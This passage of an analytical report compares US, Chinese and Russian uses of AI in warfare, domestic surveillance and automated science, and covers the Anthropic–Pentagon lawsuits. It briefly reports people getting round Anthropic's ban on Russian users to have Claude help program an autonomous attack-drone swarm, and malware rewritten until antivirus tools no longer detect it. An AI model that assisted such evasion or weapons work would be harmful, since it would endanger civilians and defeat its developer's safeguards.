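So far the drone command is only a plan, and Cancian (2026), in *Reshaping Defense*, expects it and Hegseth's other initiatives to take a long time. The services don't all seem to share Hegseth's priorities. Scripps News' *Hegseth announces a new drone command and cuts to 20% of generals* reports that the US Army recently told a battalion in Europe that specialised in drone warfare to return to being ordinary infantry, and that members of Congress from both parties asked why.

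The best evidence of American use comes from the war with Iran, which began at the end of February 2026. The Pentagon says it has sent thousands of robotic systems to the Middle East for the war, according to *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), a retelling of the Pentagon's press release. Robotic systems don't necessarily choose anything for themselves.

In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said that his staff used several AI tools to sort through data in seconds, and that people would always make the final decision about what to shoot. The Washington Post reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that Maven, with Anthropic's general model Claude built in, had suggested and ranked hundreds of targets while officers planned the strikes. If both accounts are right, AI helped detect, identify and rank targets, and people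 decided which ones to strike. Neither account shows how long an officer looked at each recommendation. Pentagon policy allows more autonomy than Cooper described, since it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to approve every strike.

### China: doctrine and purchases

Chinese military writers divide modern war into three stages. Mechanised war depends on engines and armour, and "informationized" war on the networks that connect sensors to weapons. In "intelligentized" war, machines also interpret the information and help commanders decide. In theory, the side whose software interprets the battle faster can act before the other side has worked out what is happening. The Chinese government's 2019 defence white paper described this kind of war as on the horizon. Xi told the Communist Party's congress in 2022 to speed up work on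 unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities, so he does endorse military AI, although he leaves it out of his speeches on AI.

The Pentagon describes the doctrine in its annual reports to Congress on Chinese military power. It says China's army wants to use networks and AI to find weak points in an enemy's whole system of forces, such as a communications hub or a fuel depot, and then strike them with whichever service is best placed. Its December 2025 report lists unmanned systems, intelligence work, decision support, cyber operations and information campaigns among the army's uses of AI. American officials have access to secret intelligence, but nobody outside government can check it, and they also use China's progress to justify their own budgets. Their reports are therefore more reliable on what China is attempting than on how well it is doing.

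For *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched about 66,000 procurement records from the Chinese army and state arms industry. The records dated from 2020 and included 343 contracts for AI equipment. About a third of the contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, chiefly drones, and nearly a fifth were for intelligence and surveillance, followed by maintenance and logistics. Target recognition and command systems, which matter most to the idea of intelligentized warfare, made up only a few per cent each. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies. The researchers estimated that the army spent over $1.6 billion a year on AI, which was under 1 per cent of China's official defence budget and comparable to the Pentagon's AI spending at the time.

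A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), used a larger and newer sample. Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024, then looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two. The big state arms groups and their institutes were still the leading suppliers, but universities and younger private companies also won many contracts. About two-thirds of those companies were founded in 2010 or later. These results suggest that military-civil fusion, the official policy of getting civilian technology into the armed forces, is at least producing contracts.

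The two studies cover different periods and count different things, so the eightfold difference between their totals does not show that Chinese purchases rose eightfold. Neither sample includes secret contracts, and an army is most likely to buy its most sensitive systems in secret, which may explain why target recognition looks so rare in the 2020 data. Counting contracts also gives a translation service the same weight as a drone swarm.

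A contract also doesn't prove that a weapon works. China showed uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground robots at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, but no foreign observer has seen most of them in combat. Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), another CSET study, reviews articles in which some Chinese military specialists worry about poor data, weak networks and whether commanders could trust the systems.

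For similar reasons, little is known about where the Chinese army keeps people involved in decisions. In United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, China has favoured banning only weapons that meet every condition on a list, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. Hardly any real weapon would meet them all, so China could support such a ban and still build drones that select their own targets. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Xi accepted in November that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, though this account comes from the American side.

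### Russia: shown and claimed autonomy

Russia has less theory about AI than China but has fought much more in recent years. In November 2025 its defence ministry announced that it had formed a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, to bring together drone units and spread their methods. It did so because of the war in Ukraine, where drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties, by one estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Pilots fly most of these Ukrainian drones by hand, however, so the estimate shows how important drones are but little about AI.

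Russian forces put AI on some of their weapons. Rob Lee, a specialist on the Russian military, told the BBC that they strike the city of Zaporizhzhia with AI-equipped Molniya drones and Kyiv with AI-equipped Gerans, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). The Molniya is a cheap drone shaped like a small aeroplane, and the Geran is Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed. Lee said the target recognition still makes many mistakes. He expects Russia to build more Gerans and cheap cruise missiles in 2027 and to fit AI to both.

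Wreckage supports part of this. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone called the V2U, which navigates by comparing what its camera sees with stored pictures of the ground. It carried a small Chinese-made computer with a processor from the American company Nvidia, and the Ukrainians said it could look for targets by itself. Ukraine has reason to exaggerate the threat from Russian weapons, but it published photographs of the parts. The photographs are good evidence that the drone had the equipment to recognise objects, but not that it ever chose a target without human involvement.

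Dubow (2026) goes further, writing in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* that on 6 July 2026 a drone that had lost contact with its operator selected targets in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. If Lee is right about the error rate, civilian deaths would be an expected result of autonomous target selection. But the article is an opinion piece, and a missing radio signal would not prove the claim, because a drone is also silent when it tracks a target its pilot chose earlier or flies to stored coordinates. Investigators would need the drone's software, and preferably its logs. It may also not have been the first such case. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones able to attack without a data link, but did not establish that any of them had killed someone unaided.

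Another Russian project shows autonomy only in development. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse of Claude, including by a small team in Russia that had used it to write software for a swarm of attack drones. Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm* (2026) reported that the drones would choose their own targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. The team trained its recognition model on combat footage from Ukraine and loaded the software onto real circuit boards, but it isn't clear whether the drones flew. CNA's *Russian team ‘misused’ Claude AI to train a killer drone* (2026) reported that the developers began in May and hid their location to get around Anthropic's ban on Russian users.

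It is also unclear whether this was a government project. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic concluded that the developers were not a Russian state entity. A commentary in the Ukrainian magazine Focus links them to the Russian Academy of Sciences and to defence ministry funding. Both could be true, since a ministry can pay freelancers. Either way, the project is poor evidence of what Russia has in service.

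The chip shortage affects Russia's military AI less than its general models, so export controls can hold back those models while Russia's drones keep getting better. A drone needs one small processor, which costs hundreds of dollars and is easy to smuggle among civilian electronics. Training a leading general model takes tens of thousands of large chips, and purchases on that scale are hard to hide. Sber, the bank behind the Russian model GigaChat, now wants Chinese chips to develop it, according to Világgazdaság. But China's own technology companies compete for the same chips, and the best Chinese chip, from Huawei, is still behind an Nvidia chip that is no longer the newest.

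Nobody outside the Russian government knows how much Russia spends on military AI, because much of the defence budget is secret and it has no public line for AI. Russia's rules on human control are also unclear. Its diplomats say that people should keep control of weapons, but they oppose a binding treaty and would leave each state to define control for itself. In practice, how much control people keep depends on conditions at the front. Where jamming is heavy, a drone that cannot finish its attack alone is often wasted, so the Russian and Ukrainian armies both have reason to automate the last step of an attack, and then perhaps the step before it.

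### Do armed forces need AGI?

Most of the AI these armies have in service doesn't need general intelligence. According to DIU's *Autonomous Warfare*, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, concentrates on unmanned systems, automatic target recognition, computer vision and defence against drones. Narrow models can do all of this, and those on drones have to be small because a drone has little battery power and a fraction of a second to react. When a recognition model confuses a tractor with a tank through smoke, a better camera or more training images of tanks in smoke will usually fix the problem more cheaply than general intelligence would.

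The case for general models is strongest away from the front line. A planning staff reads reports in several languages, compares possible operations, works out fuel and ammunition needs, and rewrites everything when the situation changes. No narrow model covers all these tasks. Hegseth's battle management agents are supposed to help with this work. Annett and Giordano noted in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that the Pentagon also planned to put xAI's general model Grok on its classified and unclassified networks.

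The Chinese army is interested too. Reuters reported in October 2025 that its purchasing notices had begun to mention DeepSeek, a Chinese general-purpose AI model. Researchers at a university in Xi'an said that a system based on DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. These figures are the researchers' own, and they measure speed, not whether the assessments were good enough to be useful to a commander.

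There is evidence that a state has used AI in cyber operations. Anthropic found that hackers linked to the Russian state had used Claude against more than 20 organisations, including Ukrainian and European military bodies, for everything from fake emails to stealing data, according to Tom's Hardware. The commentary in Focus describes a system that detected when antivirus programs recognised the hackers' malware and rewrote the code until they no longer did. A better general model would probably write better attacks, and defenders need good models for the same reason. Because the two sides are competing directly, a lead of a few months could be worth having. But Világgazdaság argues that AI mainly multiplies skills people already have, so an experienced Russian hacker is still dangerous without the best model in the world.

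General models can also help to build narrow ones. The Russian team could not run a frontier model on its drones, but it used one to write much of the software for a small model that could run on them. Anthropic's report covers six cases in which people used Claude to develop weapons or to gather information and parts for weapons programmes. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen, according to CNA. Drones don't carry general models, but if those models become much better at engineering, the country with the best ones may get better drones sooner.

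An army therefore has reason to want the best general models available, but this doesn't mean it needs AGI. Hegseth's 30-day rule is consistent with this. He thinks that months matter, but he is content to wait until companies release their models to the public, when his rivals can often get them too (the Russian developers needed only a commercial service that hid their location). A government that expected AGI to decide wars would probably want the strongest models before their release, and would want to stop anyone else from using them. AGI would have great military value, since it could do the work of a whole planning staff or weapons laboratory. But neither the unclassified part of Hegseth's memorandum nor the Chinese purchasing notices that CSET studied show an army organising itself around AGI.

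## How far do the three states use AI for surveillance?

China uses AI for surveillance more widely than Russia or the United States, and its police have been buying AI surveillance systems for over a decade. Russia has a capable face-recognition system in Moscow but controls internet traffic much more crudely. In the United States, the best-documented uses are in immigration enforcement and intelligence. The US government also spent much of 2026 in court with Anthropic after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its model for mass surveillance of Americans.

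### What AI adds

AI mainly reduces the labour that surveillance requires. Secret police forces operated without it, but they needed many people. East Germany's Stasi employed about 91,000 in 1989, or one for every 180 inhabitants, and still could not listen to every telephone call.

A face-recognition model turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, and two pictures of the same person give similar lists. This lets a computer compare a passer-by with millions of stored faces. In 2020 a police system in Hangzhou matched a man on the street to a fugitive, and officers arrested him within 17 minutes. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), took this case from the Chinese police ministry's newspaper, which had little reason to report failures.

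Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that police in Xinjiang used and reported in 2019 that it fed a database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The platform combined data on people from checkpoints, phones, vehicles and household electricity meters, and it sent officers the names of people to investigate.

Language models make it cheap to read large amounts of text. If a police force collected a million 100-word messages a day, it would need more than 800 people to read them, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours. A small language model could do the same work for perhaps tens of dollars. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts whose users were debugging code for a surveillance tool of this kind. The users claimed that the tool collected social media posts about protests in Western countries and sent reports to the Chinese authorities, though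 OpenAI could not verify this.

The last step is to flag a post or a person for action. Ryan and colleagues describe Chinese censorship systems that flag and delete banned posts within seconds. Flagging people is riskier because suspects are rare, as tanks are in tank recognition, so most of the people a system flags may have done nothing. Early versions of the Xinjiang platform wrongly classified some people as high risk, and police had orders to follow the platform's output without question.

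### Language models in Chinese policing

Chinese police forces began announcing uses of DeepSeek soon after it became famous in January 2025. Ryan and colleagues collected several of these announcements. Hangzhou said in February that it had added DeepSeek to its "City Brain", a platform that combines data from cameras and sensors across the city. Police in Weiyuan, a county in the poor province of Gansu, said their system could analyse suspects' movements and the features of vehicles. A prison authority in Fujian is using the model to link prisoners' communications, family backgrounds and risk reports, and to predict their behaviour.

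Chinese prosecutors also use language models. In 2023, prosecutors in Shanghai began training one on more than 200,000 legal documents, and it now reviews evidence and recommends sentences. If the model recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why and send a form up for approval. Officials say that AI only assists, but busy prosecutors will probably disagree with it less often if doing so means extra paperwork. Defendants are in a weak position to object, and Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024. Two academics who saw inside an older Shanghai system found that it weighed more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history, and that prosecutors told the defence only its final recommendation.

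Every company that offers a chatbot in China must censor it. Under a national standard issued in 2025, developers are to exclude any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the material is "illegal or undesirable", and to test their models on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The rules have created a market for censorship software, which Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell to smaller firms. Ryan and colleagues read more than 100 job advertisements for censors and concluded that companies still need human reviewers for political and cultural judgement that the software lacks.

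Most of these tools also have ordinary uses. A City Brain manages traffic, for example, and a court might want faster paperwork. The minority-language models are harder to explain this way. The Chinese state is paying for models that can process Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean text, video and audio because companies see little profit in such small languages. It says openly that the purpose is to monitor and control communication in these languages.

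OpenAI's threat report of October 2025 describes a similar aim. A user with apparent links to the Chinese government asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of Uyghurs' movements. It isn't publicly known whether the police built the system.

The ASPI study has the same weakness in places. It relies heavily on vendors' advertisements and on announcements by local officials, who had good reason in 2025 to look enthusiastic about DeepSeek. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments, paid for the work. But the study is careful on the main point and describes generative AI in the city networks as still at an early stage.

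### Unrest and police purchases: the "AI-tocracy" study

*AI-tocracy*, a 2023 paper by the economists Beraja, Kao and two colleagues, offers the best evidence on whether surveillance AI works and whether police buy it because they fear protest. Announcements can't show either. The paper also examines whether police purchases help or hold back Chinese AI companies.

The study combined three sets of data. The first, from a global database of news reports, covered 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and threats such as boycotts. The second came from searching almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, held in the finance ministry's records, for purchases from 7,837 companies that make face-recognition AI. The third covered each company's exports and the new software it registered with the government.

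Police bought more face-recognition AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (roughly, a city and the surrounding countryside) rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 episodes, police purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. That is roughly 0.7 of a contract, against an average of 1.7 per quarter. The average prefecture had only 2.4 episodes in a quarter, so one small protest changed very little. Purchases were barely higher just before the unrest and jumped in the quarter after it, which suggests that police were reacting to it.

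Something else, such as a factory boom, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the economists used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm may prevent a protest in one city, and the police budget has no influence on the storm. The economists used a statistical procedure to select the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations, and then looked only at the unrest that the weather predicted. The effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The method fails if the weather affects police purchases in some other way, for instance by damaging the local economy, but the result held when they controlled for local income and government revenue.

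They used the weather again to test whether the technology suppresses unrest. A simple comparison would mislead because places with more unrest buy more AI, which would make it look useless or harmful. They found that weather that normally brings unrest brought less of it where police already owned more AI. A stock of police AI one standard deviation larger cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, and the reduction was larger where police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no clear difference, nor did AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on purchases. The estimates are barely statistically significant in some versions of the analysis, and cities did not get the AI at random, so police forces that buy a lot of it may be more effective in other ways.

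The economists also looked at companies whose first government contract came from the police in a place with recent unrest. Within two years, these companies had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. A likely reason is that the police contracts gave the companies more data. One 2018 contract with a police department in Heilongjiang called for a face-recognition system covering at least 30 million people, and a company that trains its software on that many faces can use what it learns in a product for shops.

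Companies might gain from any government contract, so the economists also compared police contractors with firms that had won their first contract from other public bodies in the same restless places. The police contractors still produced about ten more products. Adjusting for company size and contract value reduces the gap to about four, and in one version it is no longer statistically significant. Beraja and colleagues argue, however, that this adjustment removes part of the real effect. Police contractors were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, a large difference in an industry where few companies export. Companies without contracts did not seem to suffer.

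The study is evidence of what local police wanted after local trouble, because its main analysis covers purchases by prefectures and leaves out those by provinces and the central government. It is explicitly not offered as proof that China develops AI in order to control its people. It does not claim that Chinese AI innovation comes mainly from repression, or that AI is the main reason for the country's stability. The analysis also ends before the boom in language models, and it can't show whether face recognition drew talent away from other kinds of AI.

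The study shows that the two purposes, industrial growth and order, help each other. An official who cared only about growth would have a reason to approve of police contracts, and one who cared only about order would have a reason to support AI companies. The contracts alone are therefore not enough to tell which of the two Beijing cares about more.

### Russia: Moscow's cameras and a blunter internet

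Russia has good face-recognition software. Beraja and colleagues note that Chinese and Russian companies took five of the top ten places in an accuracy test run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Moscow, which has more than 200,000 cameras, connected such software to its street and metro cameras on a large scale in 2020.

Russian police use face recognition against protesters. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of him online and arrested him in the metro a few days later, apparently using face recognition, and a court fined him 20,000 roubles. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. The same year, Reuters examined more than 2,000 court cases and concluded that face recognition cameras had played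 an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Police stopped some people in the metro before they had protested.

The war gave the system another use, helping to enforce the draft. In April 2023 Moscow's military commissar told TASS that the city would use its cameras, which can recognise people in the metro, to find men due for conscription. Parliament had just allowed the army to serve call-up papers electronically and to bar men who ignored them from leaving the country.

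Russia's control of the internet is less precise. A 2019 law requires telecoms companies to install government-controlled boxes that inspect traffic and can slow or block it. When the regulator, Roskomnadzor, used them to slow Twitter in March 2021, it also slowed reddit.com and microsoft.com, because it targeted every address containing "t.co", Twitter's link shortener. More recently, the authorities have often switched off mobile internet across whole regions, which they say is mainly to hinder Ukrainian drones. They would have less need to do this if they could block only the traffic they feared.

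Russia's internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, wants AI to help it censor the internet. In 2023 it introduced Oculus, a system that searches images and video for banned material. Oculus cost less than $1 million and was supposed to check 200,000 images a day, a small fraction of what Russians post. Forbes Russia reported in January 2026 that the regulator planned to spend 2.27 billion roubles, or about $29 million, on filtering traffic with machine learning. These sums are small even for Russia. Hardware is also a constraint. A Reuters investigation found that Moscow's face-recognition system relied partly on Nvidia and Intel chips, which Russia can no longer buy openly.

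### The United States: immigration and intelligence

The American government openly uses AI to find people it wants to deport. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agreed to pay the data company Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that links government records to help officers choose whom to arrest and track who has left. ICE officers also use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to compare a stranger's face with government photographs. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department was using AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for Hamas, so that it could cancel their visas. A budget law passed in July 2025 provided about $6 billion for border technology, including towers, sensors and AI.

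These uses are technically similar to some Chinese ones. The main difference is that Americans can sue over them, newspapers can publish the contracts, and judges sometimes rule against the government. These protections often come late. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter, and he waited more than four years for a settlement that limited how the city's police use the technology.

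Intelligence agencies reveal much less. The Central Intelligence Agency said in 2023 that it was building a chatbot to help analysts search public information. The agencies also buy data about Americans. In a report declassified in 2023, a panel that advised the director of national intelligence warned that commercial data now includes sensitive details, such as where people's phones have been, that the government could once obtain only through targeted searches. Agencies generally don't need a warrant to buy this data. They could use AI to combine their purchases into a picture of almost anyone's life, and this may be legal.

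### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A central issue in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was whether legal surveillance is always acceptable. Anthropic would let the military use Claude for nearly everything, but ruled out mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and said that a private supplier could not decide how the armed forces used a product they had bought, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

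After the talks failed, Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. Days earlier, he had proposed using the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to force Anthropic to provide its technology. It is hard to reconcile treating the company as essential with treating it as too dangerous to buy from.

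Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March. The military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran at the time, according to Washington Post reporting cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. On 27 August Lin ruled for the company on four of its five claims. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her conclusion that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She found that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but had illegally punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond.

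The Pentagon won the other case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for Trump. Two of the three judges held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the military thought its contract allowed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the two judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought that only its actions mattered under this law. They also said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions.

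Both rulings can therefore stand. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the Washington ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to hear the case again. A week later 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had announced his decision before finding reasons for it, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government asked the court on 18 November to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured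 the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request still appeared to be pending in early December.

The dispute is weaker evidence of what the American government wants than it may seem. The Pentagon never said it planned mass surveillance of Americans, and it would have made the same demand if it only objected to a supplier setting limits on its work. Soon after the blacklisting, OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the agreement excluded domestic mass surveillance, though its limits relied heavily on existing law. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon was willing to accept some written limit.

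But the demand for "any lawful use" mattered in practice, because both of Anthropic's restrictions could have ruled out lawful uses. Buying and combining data on millions of people may be lawful, and Pentagon policy does not require a person to approve every strike.

### How surveillance ranks

Of the three states, China gives surveillance the clearest place in its official plans. In 2018, Xi listed public security among the uses of AI. The government's current "AI+" programme is mainly about spreading AI through the economy, but it also calls for AI's "deep integration" in social management. None of the three parts of Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan is about policing. Putin includes security in his long lists of what AI will change, but he talks far more about protecting Russians from foreign models than about watching Russians.

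Spending on AI surveillance is hard to compare across the three states. China's governments spent about 1.24 trillion yuan on domestic security in 2017, nearly a fifth more than on defence, according to the researcher Adrian Zenz. That figure includes the pay of police, judges and prison guards, and nobody has separated out the spending on AI. Local governments paid most of the total, through thousands of budgets. Contracts for "smart city" systems are also hard to classify because the same cameras can serve traffic control and the police.

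Even careful counts of China's face-recognition contracts disagree. Beraja and colleagues report that face-recognition companies had 28,023 public security contracts and 6,557 with other public bodies, which would put the police share at about 80 per cent. But the averages in their summary table imply that, at prefecture level, the police signed only about 43 per cent of the contracts and other bodies signed over 18,000, nearly three times the 6,557 given in the text. Neither count can safely be used as the police share of Chinese AI unless we know how the two differ.

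Spending on surveillance AI is also hard to measure in the United States and Russia. The United States has about 18,000 separate police agencies, and it publishes little more than overall totals for intelligence ($76.5 billion for the main civilian-led programme in fiscal year 2024), with no figure for AI. In Russia, the city of Moscow pays for its own cameras, and the security services keep their budgets secret. The known American and Russian contracts for surveillance AI are worth tens of millions of dollars each, far less than the billions the Pentagon wants for drones, but these contracts may be a small part of the total.

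Some critics of Beijing argue that surveillance is the real aim of Chinese AI policy and that its stated industrial goals are a cover. They have a serious case. Chinese police were buying AI on a large scale years before DeepSeek became well known. Every public chatbot has to pass a political test. The state also pays for minority-language models that the market would not provide, so that it can monitor speakers of those languages.

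Stronger evidence suggests, however, that control is not China's main purpose for AI. Only 14 per cent of the face-recognition companies that Beraja and colleagues studied had won a public security contract, although police should be more important customers for face recognition than for any other branch of AI. In 2025 Xi told the Politburo to concentrate on chips, basic software and applications, and a government that cared only about control would not need to push AI into factories and laboratories. Censorship rules apply even to AI that companies build for purposes other than control, which also suggests that control is not the whole purpose. The Party seems to treat political control as a condition that all AI must meet, and surveillance as one of several things it wants AI for. China's statements, spending and deployed systems show that surveillance is a priority, but there is no good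 evidence that it ranks above economic growth.

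## What are the three states doing to automate scientific research?

The United States has put its effort to automate science under one official and named it the Genesis Mission. It has paid for nearly 300 projects, but Congress has not yet approved the largest sum the administration wants. China started earlier and works through many institutes, some of which have run robotic laboratories for years. Russia has good researchers but little equipment, and its national measures are still mostly instructions to write plans.

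### The Genesis order

Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) compares it to the Manhattan Project and presents it as part of a race for global dominance in AI. Trump put the Department of Energy in charge, which runs 17 national laboratories and owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers.

The mission centers on a shared computer system called the American Science and Security Platform. Trump wants it to combine the laboratories' supercomputers with scientific data federal agencies have collected over decades. Researchers would use both to train scientific foundation models, which learn from data such as crystal structures or protein sequences instead of mainly from web text. AI agents would then "test new hypotheses" and automate routine work, and robotic laboratories would carry out experiments.

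Suppose a chemist wants a membrane that lets lithium through and holds magnesium back. On the finished platform, a model trained on past results would suggest thousands of candidates, and a supercomputer simulation would eliminate most of them. An agent would write instructions for a robot to test the remaining few, and the robot's measurements would go back into the model before the next round. Darío Gil, the energy under secretary who leads the mission, calls this a "closed-loop system".

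Trump gave the energy secretary 60 days, until 23 January 2026, to list at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. The secretary had 90 days to find the available computers, 120 to choose the first data and models, and 240 to review which laboratories had suitable robots. Within 270 days, by 21 August, he was to "seek to demonstrate" that the platform could work on at least one challenge. Because this wording requires only an attempt, the department could miss the target and still comply.

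In the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), officials promised to double "the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade", which would take growth of about 7 per cent a year. This is the mission's best-known goal, though it isn't in the order. The officials did not define productivity there, and the choice of measure matters because AI can easily double the number of papers without doubling the number of useful drugs.

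The goal looks very ambitious on one common measure, which divides American economic growth by the number of researchers, adjusted for their wages. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in 2020 that this measure had been falling by about 5 per cent a year for decades. Genesis would have to reverse that decline before it could double the measure.

Trump's order included no funding, McKenzie reported in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (2025). It made several tasks "subject to available appropriations", so their scale depended on Congress.

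### What Genesis has funded and built

The department began with money it already had. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, a large 2025 budget law had given it $150 million for civilian AI-for-science work and $115 million for its nuclear weapons agency, and most of the rest comes from the department's ordinary budget. In December 2025 the department announced $320 million in awards, largely to national laboratories, Zhang reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025).

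In March 2026 the Energy Department invited teams to compete for another $293 million by working on 26 published challenges. Small teams would get $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months and large teams would have three years, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Gil said the response was about two and a half times larger than for any previous call in the department's history. Universities lead 168 of the first 278 winning projects, government laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*.

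By October the total had reached 297 projects, including 12 new large ones that will share $159 million, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The department had already allocated $250 million in July. Together the two sums come to $409 million, well over the $293 million on offer, so the department must have either found more money or counted the awards differently. Adding up the announcements is therefore not a reliable way to calculate the cost of Genesis.

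The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reports a far larger total, committed by more than 15 federal agencies. The agencies will contribute research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities. They can spend only what Congress gives them, so much of the $5 billion is probably existing research money under a new name. Relabelling can still change what scientists do, because an agency that counts a grant towards Genesis will prefer applicants who use AI.

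The platform exists in an early form. The department showed it at a summit in Washington on 22 July, a month before the 270-day deadline, but the demonstration was a pre-recorded video, and some in the audience felt let down, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. Users sign in once, choose among leading commercial models without going through procurement, and connect them to simulation software and laboratory data. The single sign-on took months because each laboratory had its own accounts and rules. The platform should save researchers time, but on this evidence it mainly makes existing tools easier to access and does not make discoveries itself.

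The American Institute of Physics reported that the laboratories planned to deploy two new AI supercomputers, Lux and Equinox, during 2026.

Most of the projects are too new to judge. A nine-month project that started in July 2026 will end in the spring of 2027. The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M* describes one of the large new projects, AXIS, in which chemical language models will propose molecules that bind particular rare-earth metals and release them when a voltage is applied. Scientists will test the proposals in the laboratory and with neutron beams. If AXIS works as the department hopes, American companies could separate rare earths more efficiently. Gil says that the large teams "have already demonstrated what is possible", but he chose them and has an interest in their success.

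### Cuts to other research

While the administration was promoting AI for science, it asked Congress to cut the 2026 budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), a main source of university research grants, by 57 per cent. Congress instead gave the agency $8.8 billion, slightly less than the year before, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. The foundation also cancelled more than a thousand existing grants in 2025.

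AI could in principle make up for lost money, but the numbers are unfavourable. If Congress had agreed to the 57 per cent cut, and scientists had then become twice as productive with the remaining 43 per cent, they would have produced 86 per cent as much as before. And they would have had to wait up to ten years for the doubling. (This assumes that output rises in step with spending, which is too simple, but a smaller budget would hardly make the doubling easier.)

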